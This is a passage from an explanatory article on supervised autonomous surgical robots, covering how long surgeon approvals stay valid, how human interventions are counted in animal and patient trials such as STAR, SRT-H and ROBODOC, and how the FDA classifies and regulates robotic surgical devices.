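Real drift may be much slower. At the 0.6 millimetres an hour that Stieglitz and colleagues' figures imply, drift would take more than three hours to use up the remaining 2 millimetres. But their average starting error was 2.9 millimetres, which would leave only 0.1 millimetres, or about ten minutes. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* gives starting errors of 1.8 to 5.0 millimetres for registration by landmarks on the head. At 5 millimetres, the approval would be invalid from the start, and the surgeon would need a better registration before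 any time limit made sense.

The second illustration covers changes that happen at random moments, such as a bleed or a bump to the table. Suppose relevant changes arrive once every 20 minutes on average, independently of each other, and nobody notices them until the next check. The chance of at least one within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/20). To keep it below 5%,

t < −20 × ln(0.95) ≈ 1.03 minutes, or about 62 seconds.

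Better detection allows an authorisation to last much longer. If sensors or the surgeon caught 90% of the changes immediately, unnoticed ones would occur once every 200 minutes, and the same 5% limit would allow about ten minutes. Designers may therefore gain more from improving the sensors than from shortening the timer.

The 5% applies to each window, not to the whole operation. Over an hour, the patient would still have about three relevant changes, however often the surgeon renewed the approval. The 62-second window limits how long the robot works from an outdated picture. After an unnoticed change, that would be about half a minute on average, long enough for a tool to travel 60 millimetres at 2 millimetres per second, the kidney robot's top speed in tissue.

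### When the patient moves suddenly

A sudden shift should therefore end the approval immediately, even if little of the allotted time has passed. In the first illustration, somebody leaning on the patient's leg could use up the remaining 2 millimetres in a second, with nearly four minutes left. The drift rate used to set the four-minute limit would no longer apply.

*Unexpected fenestration of the lateral femoral cortex during robot-assisted THA* (Rhyu, Chun and colleagues, 2012) describes a possible case of this. The surgeons were using a robot to replace a 73-year-old woman's hip, and had completed and verified the registration without problems. Near the end of the milling, they noticed that the sound had changed. They stopped the robot and found a hole about 1.5 centimetres wide and 8 centimetres long in the side of her thigh bone. They repaired it with a long implant stem, a bone graft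 and wires.

The robot's monitor was supposed to stop it if the bone moved, but the team had attached the monitor less than 5 millimetres from the clamp holding the bone. A bone that pivots at its clamp hardly moves near the clamp, even when the far end swings a long way. The team tested this explanation on a model bone by moving the far end until the robot stopped. The far end moved 45.3 millimetres before the robot stopped when the monitor was 1 centimetre from the clamp, and 15.7 millimetres when it was 5 centimetres away.

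Rhyu and colleagues recommend a distance of at least 5 centimetres, which the manufacturer's technical guide did not mention. They can't prove that the bone moved during the operation, but their explanation is plausible. If it is correct, the surgeon approved a good plan with a good registration, and the approval became invalid without the robot detecting it. A time limit of a few minutes might have prompted the team to check the bone again, but it could equally have expired too late.

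Event limits therefore need a backup that doesn't rely on the same sensor. The surgeon can touch a known point on the bone during a pause, or compare the plan with the live view. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* argues that surgeons need to be able to verify a registration at any time during an operation. Its researchers overlaid the planned anatomy on the surgeon's view of the patient and compared it with blood vessels on the brain's surface in 242 cases, and with landmarks in the bone in 85. This kind of check is quick enough to repeat because a surgeon can easily see whether a drawn vessel lies on top of the real one.

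### How quickly approvals went out of date in simulations

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often an approval stops being valid before a machine acts on it. The study simulated five self-adjusting computer systems, none of them surgical: a wireless sensor network, a cloud service, an online marketplace, an object detector and a job scheduler. A language model can approve or reject each adjustment in such a system, but the system keeps changing while the model processes the request. If the model takes two seconds and the system updates every quarter of a second, the approval arrives eight steps late.

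The researchers tested each proposed action against a fixed rule, then tested it again using the state of the system eight steps later. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in the job scheduler and 48.4% in the sensor network, with the other systems in between. Some rejections became approvals, which meant missed opportunities but no danger. Among actions that were acceptable when first checked, 3.4% to 24.7% had become unacceptable eight steps later.

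Waiting longer affected the systems very differently. In the sensor network, nearly half the verdicts had changed after one step, and further delay made little difference. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. A single time limit for all five systems would have been too long for some and needlessly short for others, and the same is probably true of a single limit for surgery on bone and bowel.

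Shraga and colleagues' remedy calculates a separate window for each approval:

window = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change

The calculation is the same as in the four-minute illustration, except that the computer estimates the drift from its latest measurements. If the approval is older than its window, the system takes a fallback action instead of the approved one. This reduced the share of approvals that became invalid to between 0% and 1.8%.

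A rule can prevent bad approvals by rejecting nearly everything, so its effect on performance matters too. The researchers measured that effect only in the sensor network, where their remedy cut bad approvals from 24.0% to zero and left the average performance score unchanged at −960. Rejecting every approval older than a fixed age lowered the score to −1,200. This is decent evidence that a window based on current conditions can work better than a fixed deadline, though it comes from one simulated network.

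The study has other limits. Steps lasted different amounts of time in each simulator, so delays with the same number of steps differed in seconds. The main experiment used the fixed rule in place of the language model, to separate the effect of delay from the model's mistakes. The remedy also relies on a running average of recent changes, so it can lag behind a sudden jump, just as a forecast based on slow drift would lag behind a slipping leg.

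None of the percentages apply to operating rooms, but the method might work there if a robot can measure how close the tissue is to a limit and how fast it is moving. Shraga and colleagues also propose a "freshness contract", in which each approval records what was checked, when the underlying information was collected, when the approval expires and what the system will do then. Such contracts could be used in surgical robots even without the formula, and the record would be very useful to anyone investigating an accident.

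### How far a learned policy should go before looking again

This problem develops faster in robots with learned policies. Some policies predict a whole series of movements from one set of camera images, and the robot then makes those movements without using new images. The later predictions are usually less reliable, because the tissue may not respond as predicted. Errors build up if the robot updates its predictions too rarely, but updating them too often can make its movements jerky.

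Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, let the robot decide when to look. Their policy turns random noise into a series of movements. The software runs it twice, with almost identical noise, and measures the distance between the two predictions at each step i:

δᵢ = ‖Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ − Aᵢ⁽²⁾‖

If a tiny change in the noise leads to a very different movement, the prediction is probably unreliable. The robot therefore follows the first prediction until δᵢ exceeds a set limit or jumps sharply from one step to the next. It then takes new images and predicts again.

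The researchers tested this on artificial tissue with a two-armed robot resembling the da Vinci. In one task, the robot had to reach a marked spot, lift it and cut it away. It succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 for the same policy with a fixed number of steps. The gain was smaller when the robot had to pick up a needle and pass it between its arms, with successes rising from 11 to 12 out of 20.

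Much of the benefit may come from choosing a sensible fixed number of steps. In a separate comparison with ten runs of each version, the robot completed the cut four times with the longest fixed series, six times with the best fixed length and seven times with the adaptive method. The one-run difference between the last two could easily be chance. The pattern within a trial is more informative. The robot carried out an average of 24 steps before looking again when lifting tissue, but only 17 when cutting. Su and colleagues also name pulling on tissue and exchanging instruments as moments when predictions tend to drift.

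The researchers recorded their training data at 30 frames a second. If the robot moves at that rate, a series of 17 steps takes less than 0.6 seconds. A surgeon couldn't approve each series, so the software has to renew its own predictions within a longer authorisation from the surgeon. For example, the surgeon might authorise the robot to cut away one piece of tissue, and the robot could check new images dozens of times as it cuts. It would need new permission if the latest images showed that the piece had torn or that a vessel ran through it.

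The surgeon's approval may no longer be valid even if two predictions match. Both predictions come from the same model, so they can contain the same error, and neither includes the surgeon's reasons for approving the cut.

### The case against short limits

Short limits interrupt the operation. With the 62-second window from the second illustration, a robot that moved for half an hour would need 28 renewals. If each took the surgeon ten seconds, the operation would last nearly five minutes longer, which matters if the surgeon has clamped the kidney's blood supply. The interruptions could also distract the surgeon from watching the patient.

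Frequent renewals also encourage people to approve out of habit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who are asked too often grow tired and then grant broad permissions, such as "remember my approval". An authorisation that expires every minute could therefore be worse than one that expires every ten, because the renewals might record checks that nobody made. Zhu and colleagues concede that an approver who signs without reading would defeat their laboratory protocol too. They suggest showing the approver the actual settings and hazards, and requiring two people to approve the most dangerous steps.

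An authorisation can also expire at a bad moment. A software agent whose token expires during a job can usually wait for a new one, but a surgical robot may have a needle halfway through the bowel when its authorisation expires. Tan and colleagues point out that computer systems with leases often return to an earlier saved state after a failure, which is impossible with a patient.

These are good objections to a short timer used alone, but designers can answer most of them. The robot can request renewal at pauses in the work, as STAR does after each stitch, and start a step only if it can finish before the approval expires. With four minutes left and stitches that take 90 seconds each, it would make two and then wait. It could also request renewal only when something has changed, as STAR's 3-millimetre rule does, which gives the surgeon a specific reason to look.

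A warning before expiry would let the surgeon check the picture while the robot is still working and renew the approval without stopping it. The software should never renew the approval automatically, because the time limit would then have no effect. Zhu and colleagues' protocol lets an agent keep renewing its reservation of an instrument, but the reservation only keeps other users away, and a hazardous step still requires a person's signature.

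The permission could also shrink gradually. Under one cautious rule, a robot may act only if the action would be safe in every state the world might plausibly be in. As the robot's information ages, the number of plausible states grows and fewer actions qualify. With drift of 0.5 millimetres a minute, the robot would keep an extra 0.5 millimetres from the artery for each minute since the last check. Eventually it would have nowhere left to cut and would have to ask for permission again. This avoids a sudden cut-off, but it works only if the designer has a realistic estimate of the drift.

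The robot also needs a defined safe state to enter when the authorisation expires. In the laser example, the laser has to switch off, and the ventilator has to restart at least 1.5 seconds later.

The robot's response should also depend on why the permission ended. An expired timer is only a weak sign that something is wrong, so a robot halfway through a stitch can normally finish it and then wait. If a sensor detects that the bowel has slipped by 5 millimetres, the rest of the stitch may go into the wrong place, so the robot should stop at once and leave the next move to the surgeon.

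## How often people have had to step in

Researchers have tested supervised robots on animal organs, living animals and, for a few kinds of planned cutting, patients. Nearly all report whether the robot finished the task, but they are much less consistent about reporting what people did to help it.

### Stitching bowel with STAR

In 2016 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched bowel in open surgery, both in living pigs and on pig tissue outside the body. Children's National, the American hospital that developed STAR, described this as the first demonstration of its kind on a live subject in its statement *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible*. A surgeon supervised but did not hold the instruments.

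According to HospiMedica's *Autonomous Surgical Robots Outperform Human Hands*, the researchers measured the evenness of the stitches, the pressure at which the join leaked, the time taken, the narrowing of the bowel, and the number of mistakes that meant taking the needle out of the tissue. The paper, *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), reports that the autonomous robot achieved better results overall than expert surgeons working by hand or with a teleoperated robot.

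Needle mistakes were an exception. Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) quotes the researchers as finding no significant difference in these between STAR and the surgeons, which they took as a sign that the robot was equally dexterous. But animal studies are usually small, and small studies can easily miss a real difference.

By 2022 STAR could work through keyhole incisions. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, reports that STAR joined bowel in four pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. But according to another review, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*, STAR placed only 66.28% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt in these later tests, with an average of 0.34 "suture hesitancies" per stitch.

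The smallest number of stitches that gives a 66.28% first-attempt success rate is 86, with 57 right the first time. The other 29 are 34% of the total, which matches the average number of hesitancies per stitch, so each missed stitch probably needed only one more attempt. That is a good recovery rate, but about a third of the stitches needed correcting, and the figures don't separate the robot's own retries from help by the operator.

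The operator also had to approve plans. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* describes STAR as needing only a person's approval of the plan before working independently. One operation could require many approvals, because STAR prompted the operator for a new one whenever the bowel moved too far.

The team also did a lot of preparation before the robot started. According to The Robot Report, STAR's developer, Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, said that the robot needed specially marked tissue and a rigid plan, and compared this to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route. Such preparation can reduce interventions during an operation without making the robot better at handling surprises.

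### A robot that corrects itself

The next system from Krieger's group instead learns from recordings of people operating. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% success rate "without human intervention" in tests on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot performed only part of a gallbladder removal, which was to clip and cut the two tubes connected to the gallbladder, the duct and the artery, in 17 steps.

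The software has two levels that communicate in words. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the sequence:

1. Every three seconds, the upper level looks at the five latest pictures from the endoscope. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube", and a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". It also sets a flag that indicates whether the robot needs correcting.
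2. If the flag is on, the lower level receives the correction. If it is off, the lower level receives the instruction for the next step.
3. The lower level combines these words with pictures from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement.

People taught the robot to recover by deliberately putting it into bad positions, for example by missing a grasp, and then demonstrating how to get out of them. In one video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier goes for both tubes at once, and the upper level redirects it to one. In others, the robot overshoots a tube or fails to grab the gallbladder, then tries again.

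A surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it, because the lower level takes instructions in words. Telling the robot to move its left gripper closer is much easier than taking over the controls, and the robot can then continue the task. The researchers hope to use such corrections as further training data.

The upper level chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction out of 18 kinds only 70% of the time. A wrong correction is less serious in open space, because the robot can look again three seconds later and try something else. Next to an artery, the first wrong movement might injure the patient.

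Self-correction matters more as a procedure gets longer. If a robot had a 99% chance of completing each step, it would finish all 17 steps in 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%, of operations. It would get through eight operations in a row only about a quarter of the time. Completing all 136 steps is therefore an impressive result, even on tissue that doesn't breathe or bleed. (The team did add red dye to imitate blood in a separate demonstration, and the robot coped.)

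The robot still had to pause for people to load new clips and swap the clip applier for the cutter. A nurse would normally do this, so it's reasonable not to call it intervention, but the robot could not have finished alone. It was also about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison.

The count of zero interventions also depends on how long the observers were willing to wait before stepping in. A surgeon who saw the clip applier heading for both tubes in a patient might well have stopped it, and the trial would then have recorded an intervention instead of a self-correction.

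### The 88% figure from a live pig

On 24 December 2025, the Chinese company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot tested its Toumai robot on a live 30-kilogram pig. The fullest account close to the company is an item credited to it in *医疗机器人产业资讯* (2026), Shanghai Jiao Tong University's newsletter on the medical robot industry. Like SRT-H, the software has an upper level that makes decisions and a lower level that carries them out. According to the item, the robot autonomously performed core steps, including clipping and cutting the bile duct, and the whole operation succeeded in one go.

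The item also gives the experiment's best-known number, 88%, as the success rate for individual steps in the first trial. Other accounts changed its meaning:

| Account | What the 88% describes |
|---|---|
| The item credited to the company | Success rate of individual steps in the first trial |
| Quast, in *No Hands on Deck* | Surgical steps completed on the first attempt |
| News of Bahrain's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* | Share of the procedure completed on the first attempt |

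"First attempt" may have come from the Chinese phrase for the first trial, which refers to the first animal. It could still be a fair description, because the item adds that the robot adjusted and corrected its movements as it went. "88 per cent of the procedure" is further from the original, which refers to 88% of the steps. Steps differ in length, difficulty and risk, so a robot could complete 88% of them and still fail at the only potentially fatal one.

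The company's item doesn't give the number of steps, and 7 out of 8, 15 out of 17 and 22 out of 25 all round to 88%. It also doesn't mention what people did when a step failed, or whether they placed the instruments and started each stage. Quast, who works for a patent firm, describes the operation as a gallbladder removal, but the item mentions only the clipping and cutting, not taking the gallbladder out.

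Quast noted in early 2026 that nobody had published a peer-reviewed paper on the experiment. The announcement is plausible and important evidence that a learned system can clip and cut a duct in a living animal. It is very weak evidence about how often such a system needs help, because the experiment involved only one pig and there is no account of the supervision.

### Appendectomies in four rabbits

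Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, give a much better record of who did what. They attached sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations as a surgeon removed the appendix from four live rabbits. Most of the demonstrations rehearsed the cut without electric current. They then trained a policy on the recordings and ran it on four other live rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms.

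In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, compared their position with the range in the training data and handed control to the robot. The robot was then supposed to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring up the second instrument and cut with electric current. The surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which of these four phases it was in, and could take back control at any time. The current could flow only if five conditions held, including closed jaws on the cutting instrument and an interlock under the operator's control.

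| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot finished the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with the cutting current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Starting measurements within the training range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | Not listed |
| Alive after seven days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

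In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm with its joints close to their limits. A safety controller stopped the arm before the policy could move it, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute the abort to the controller, not the policy. That distinction is useful to an engineer fixing the problem, but the robot still couldn't do the operation.

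The surgeon didn't touch the instruments or take over in any of the three completed runs, but did have to signal each change of phase. Each run had four phases, so the surgeon signalled at least three times per run, or at least nine times in 66 seconds of autonomous movement, which is about once every seven seconds.

The robot needed those inputs because the program the researchers had built to recognise the phase from the endoscope picture agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of the control steps. In simulations with the correct phase, the policy reached the appendix and closed its jaws on it in 81% of runs without pushing dangerously hard at the entry point. With a phase recogniser trained on video of the demonstrations, that fell to 25%. Each keypress was also a small authorisation, because the surgeon decided when the robot should go from lifting to cutting.

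The safety record was good for such a short test. The instruments must pivot at the hole in the abdominal wall, and a shaft that drifts sideways there can tear tissue. While the policy controlled the arms, the error at that point never exceeded 0.84 millimetres, against a limit of 5 millimetres. Every reading above the limit that day occurred while a person was controlling them remotely.

Yee and colleagues believe this was the first time a learned policy had fired an electric cutting tool in a living animal, but they may be wrong. The newsletter from Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports that another Chinese company, Tuodao, did something similar on 30 January 2026. Its robot held tissue with one arm while the other sealed and cut with an electric hook. The report does not give the number of animals or interventions.

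Other announcements also omit how often someone had to stop the robot. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. In January 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences published results for a robot that injects drugs inside the eye. It had a 100% success rate in artificial eyes, pig eyes and living animals, and its average positioning error was about 80% smaller than a surgeon's by hand. Eye injections may well need less help than an appendectomy because they are short and have a clear target.

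### Trials on patients

The most useful human evidence comes from robots that make planned cuts by themselves, which have been used in patients for decades. However, the AquaBeam trial did not count how often people stepped in.

In a 2003 German study, Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 154 patients to have a hip implant fitted either by hand or with ROBODOC. Surgeons had to switch to operating by hand in 13 of the 74 robotic cases (18%) because the system failed. That is a high rate for a robot following a fixed plan on bone. The count includes only these switches, so it leaves out other interventions, such as pausing the cutter and registering the bone again before letting the robot finish.

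Interventions are harder to count in knee replacement because many robots share the work with the surgeon. A surgeon whose hand is on the saw throughout can hardly be said to step in. The model in *ArthroCut* learned from knee replacements in 21 patients, but surgeons performed those operations with a commercial robot, and the model itself cut only an artificial knee.

News about knee robots often doesn't make clear whether the robot assisted the surgeon or cut by itself. In February 2026, for example, a hospital in Chengdu used a new Chinese robot to replace a 66-year-old woman's knee. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University newsletter describes the operation as robot-assisted and doesn't say that the robot cut by itself, so the operation shouldn't count as a trial of autonomy.

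SRT-H, Toumai and the rabbit policy worked on animals or their organs. Their intervention rates may not carry over to patients, whose anatomy varies more because of age, earlier operations and disease. The animals were also presumably healthy, while a surgeon usually removes an appendix because it is inflamed.

### Why the rates can't be compared

It would be tempting to rank these systems by their headline figures, but each figure counts something different.

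| Experiment | Headline figure | Unit | Human help outside the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, four live pigs | 66% right the first time | One stitch | Marking the tissue, approving plans |
| SRT-H, eight pig gallbladders | 100% success | One gallbladder | Loading clips, changing tools |
| Toumai, one live pig | 88% success | One step | Not reported |
| Learned policy, four live rabbits | 75% success | One animal | Placing instruments, signalling each phase |
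| ROBODOC, 74 patients | 18% switched to manual | One operation | Pauses and repeat registrations |

Changing the unit in which success is counted can reverse a ranking. STAR's 66%, the lowest success rate in the table, is counted per stitch. A robot that misses a third of its stitches and then corrects them may still produce a perfect join, so STAR's figure might have been much higher if it had been reported per animal.

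Changing the test can also change the result for the same robot. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a cheap robot arm to catch the loose thread between stitches and pull it tight, which is usually a human assistant's job. When someone held the thread still in a random direction, the best policy caught it in 75% of 20 attempts. When the robot worked alongside a surgeon stitching a silicone pad, the pair completed 92% of the stitches.

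The robot hadn't improved between the two tests. The second test counted stitches that the robot and a surgeon completed together, and a surgeon can make the robot's job easier by holding the thread where the robot will find it. People do this without thinking, and such help would be very hard to count. It may be a sign of good teamwork, but a hospital might overestimate how well the robot would perform with a less accommodating surgeon.

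The samples are also small. SRT-H succeeded in all eight operations, but a robot that failed in 31% of operations would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. For three successes in four rabbits, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Counting stitches or steps adds less information than the larger numbers suggest, because 86 stitches in four pigs are still a sample of only four animals.

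Developers often supervise their own robots. Ten of the rabbit paper's thirteen authors list an affiliation with Rosota, the Seoul company behind the work. Their interest in the robot finishing could make them slower to step in. They also know its weaknesses better than anyone, so they may set up each trial in a way that avoids trouble. Both effects would make the intervention rate lower than an ordinary surgical team would see, even without any dishonesty.

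An intervention rate depends on the supervisor as well as the robot, so a low rate is good only if patient outcomes are also good. Suppose a robot left alone would harm the patient in 5 of every 100 operations. A cautious supervisor steps in 20 times, preventing four of the failures and interrupting 16 operations that would have gone well. A relaxed supervisor steps in once and prevents one failure. The relaxed supervisor's intervention rate is 1% rather than 20%, but four patients are harmed rather than one.

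### What a trial should record

The simplest improvement would be to log everything people do from the moment they start preparing the robot, and sort it afterwards. A reader who disagrees with the researchers' definition of an intervention could then apply a different one. The log should separate at least these kinds of help:

- preparing the tissue, placing the instruments and repeating a failed set-up
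- approving or rejecting a plan
- prompting the robot, such as by signalling the next phase
- physical help, such as loading a clip or restoring a lost grip
- correcting the robot by voice or by hand, after which it continues
- stopping the robot or taking over, with a note of whether a person or the software triggered it

The categories matter because, in the kidney tumour study, counting only emergency stops would have missed every request for a new plan and made it seem that the robot needed no help.

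Each entry needs the time of the intervention, the reason for it, and the time when the problem became visible, which reviewers could find afterwards on the video. The gap between the two times would show whether people can react within a few seconds. Reviewers who didn't know which runs had gone wrong could also judge which interventions were unnecessary and which ones the supervisor missed.

The trial should report how many operations, steps and minutes of autonomous movement the log covers, and include attempts that ended before the robot moved. Yee and colleagues did this well by counting the fourth rabbit, when they could have dismissed it as a set-up error and reported a 100% success rate.

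Researchers should also decide in advance when a supervisor should step in, for example if a tool comes within 3 millimetres of an artery. Yee and colleagues fixed their criteria for accepting the trained policy before they tested it, and a trial could do the same with its supervision rules. At least some supervisors should be surgeons who didn't build the robot, and the trial report should state how much practice they had with it and what else they had to do during the operation.

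Even with better records, a team would have to complete 299 operations in a row without a takeover to show with 95% confidence that a robot needs one in fewer than 1% of operations. That is unrealistic with live animals, so the first precise takeover rates for learned policies will probably come from model organs, where researchers can repeat a task hundreds of times and deliberately introduce bleeding, a slipped grip or a bad registration.

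## How the US Food and Drug Administration treats autonomy

A company needs marketing authorisation from the FDA before it can sell a surgical robot in the United States. The FDA considers what the company intends the device to do and how much harm the device could cause. It doesn't grade robots by level of autonomy, so autonomy matters mainly when it changes the device's intended use or potential harm.

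### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as scalpels, carry little risk and must meet only general controls, which include rules on labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and most must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. Class III contains the riskiest devices, including many that keep people alive. The class largely determines how a company gets its device to market.

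| Route | When a company uses it | What the company has to show | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one | da Vinci, TSolution One |
| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate, but nothing similar exists | General and special controls can manage the risk | AquaBeam |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is in Class III | The device itself is safe and effective | Implanted defibrillators |

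The FDA also has a humanitarian exemption for devices that would treat fewer than 8,000 US patients a year. Agler explains that the probable benefit of these devices must outweigh their risk.

The FDA reviews most surgical robots through its 510(k) process, which compares a new device with an older one. According to *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), an FDA discussion paper, the two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ, as long as the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

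A series of these comparisons led to the da Vinci. AESOP, from 1993, was an arm that held a laparoscope and moved it when the surgeon spoke or pressed a pedal. A 1997 system from Intuitive added two arms with surgical instruments, and the da Vinci followed in 2000. The FDA originally accepted such machines as equivalent to devices for holding a laparoscope. In 2015 it still regulated them under the heading "Endoscope and accessories", although by then surgeons were using them to remove prostates. Autonomy could be introduced in the same gradual way, because each new robot only has to resemble one already on the market.

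A De Novo decision creates a new category that later devices can use for comparison. The AquaBeam received one in 2017. Innolitics' *DEN230084* (2024) describes another, for a robot from the Swiss company Distalmotion that is used to repair groin hernias in adults. Its new category covers systems in which the surgeon and the main controls are in the sterile area for part of the operation. The robot needed a new category even though, according to the description, a "qualified user" performs the surgery.

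A robot's class is therefore a poor guide to its autonomy. The da Vinci, the AquaBeam and the TSolution One range from Level 0 to Level 3 on the 2017 scale, but all three are in Class II. An implanted defibrillator, which gives shocks automatically, is in Class III because a failure can kill the patient.

Special controls can still affect how a surgeon supervises a robot. One of them requires surgeons to be trained in stopping the AquaBeam.

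SAGES (2025) argued in a white paper on AI regulation that the class system suits devices with fixed functions but fits poorly with machines that combine hardware, AI and varying autonomy. The criticism is fair, because software can change what a robot does long after the FDA has classified it. The FDA partly addresses this by agreeing on future changes in advance, as it did with ScoPilot, the Maestro's camera software.

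### What the name implies

The FDA used the term "robotically-assisted surgical device", or RASD, in its discussion paper for a public workshop in July 2015. It did not consider these devices to be robots, because the usual definition of a robot requires "a degree of autonomy". It concluded that no surgical robot on the market performed minimally invasive tasks autonomously. Its notice announcing the workshop described the devices as technology that lets trained doctors control and move instruments.

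The claim about the market was true only of the machines the 2015 paper covered, which work through small incisions under a surgeon's control. The name describes those machines well. But the FDA had already cleared the ARTAS, which harvests hair follicles by itself, in 2011.

The name implies that the surgeon performs the operation and the device is a tool. The FDA's early reviews were conducted on that basis. Companies showed that their robots could grasp, cut and stop bleeding, and tested them on "representative" procedures. The FDA then cleared the robots for whole specialties, such as urology, generally without assessing every operation a urologist might perform.

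Participants in the workshop wanted to keep it that way and argued that the FDA should regulate the technology like any other surgical tool, according to Medtech Insight's *Regulate Robotic Surgery Devices By Function, Not Indication, Stakeholders Tell FDA* (2015). Intuitive proposed a new system for doing so. The company would have gained, since one decision about a function could cover many operations. But the argument is sound for teleoperation. A robot that cuts accurately under a surgeon's control will probably do so in most parts of the abdomen, because the surgeon knows where to cut.

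An autonomous robot also needs that knowledge, and may have learned it from only one procedure. SRT-H clipped and cut the correct tubes on eight gallbladders, but that is very little evidence of whether it could find the artery to a kidney. A regulator would need evidence for each task and type of tissue, or a convincing reason to think that skill at one carries over to another.

The FDA's language has started to change. The agency still tells patients on its website that the usual surgical machine is not a robot, but it described its December 2026 workshop as a discussion of "robotic medical devices" with autonomous or remote capabilities.

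### Agler's list of risks

Heather Agler, deputy director of the FDA office responsible for surgical devices, gave a presentation on autonomy at a US military health research meeting on 4 August 2026. She defined autonomous devices broadly, as those that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with little or no human intervention. Her examples included surgical robots and insulin pumps that adjust their own doses.

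Agler expects several benefits from autonomy. Machines may perform tasks more consistently than people, reduce errors caused by fatigue, and bring specialised procedures to remote places and military bases. She also named six risks, which could appear in surgery like this:

| Risk | Possible example in surgery |
|---|---|
| The device carries out an error before the user can interrupt | A cutter turns towards an artery faster than the surgeon can react |
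| Patient harm | The patient bleeds uncontrollably, or the operation doesn't achieve its purpose |
| Automation rejection | The surgeon distrusts a good plan and overrides it |
| Failure to adapt | The robot doesn't recognise an artery in an unusual place |
| Automation bias | The surgeon accepts landmarks that are wrong |
| Loss of situational awareness | The surgeon takes over without knowing what the robot has just done |

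Rejection and bias are hard to fix together. A screen that constantly warns about possible mistakes may make surgeons check more carefully, but it may also make them ignore good suggestions. Surgeons should trust the robot about as much as its record justifies, and they can learn how much to trust it only if they find out when it was wrong.

The risk of an uninterruptible error is the supervisor's reaction-time problem from the kidney experiment. All the mitigations Agler suggests are forms of testing. Human factors tests could measure how quickly surgeons notice and stop a bad movement, which would fill an important gap in the research. If surgeons were too slow, the maker would have to change the design, for example by slowing the tool or adding a software-enforced boundary.

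Agler also warned companies that adding autonomy may change a device's class, and that a Class II device may then need premarket approval. This could happen through the 510(k) comparison if, for example, a company added automatic stitching to a teleoperated robot. Reviewers of the old robot had to know whether its instruments followed the surgeon's hands. For the new one, they would also have to know whether the software chose the right place for each stitch, which is arguably a different question of safety. If the FDA agreed, the new robot would not be substantially equivalent to the old one and by law would start in Class III. The company would then have to apply for premarket approval or use the De Novo route to argue that the risk was only moderate.

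The presentation set no threshold for this. Some autonomy clearly fits in Class II, since the FDA cleared ScoPilot through a 510(k). Regulators can also move a type of device to a lower class as they gain experience with it. In 2016 the FDA required premarket approval for the first insulin system that adjusted its own background dose, but in 2019 it created a Class II category for similar controllers. Automatic stitching could follow the same path, with the first company doing most of the regulatory work.

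A higher class usually requires more clinical evidence, although the AquaBeam's makers ran a 181-patient trial for a Class II device. Agler recommends consulting the FDA early. A company can describe its device in a pre-submission and receive written feedback in about 70 days, before it spends years on the wrong tests.

Companies can't avoid FDA review by having a surgeon approve everything the software suggests. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, but only if it meets four conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice and that the software doesn't process medical images. Software that plans a knee replacement from a CT scan does process medical images, so it is a medical device even if the surgeon checks every plan thoroughly.

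### The September 2026 draft guidance

The FDA published draft guidance on RASDs in September 2026, more than ten years after the 2015 workshop. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed the document as still under construction. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article from Medmarc, an insurer of medical companies, describes the draft as apparently the agency's first formal guidance on the subject.

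The draft tells companies what to include when they apply to sell a robot. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that it runs to 50 pages and covers these subjects, among others:

- the system's stability and latency, the delay between a command and the movement
- control of the instruments' motion and position
- the picture the surgeon sees
- software, wireless technology and cybersecurity
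- sterilisation
- clinical data, labelling and training

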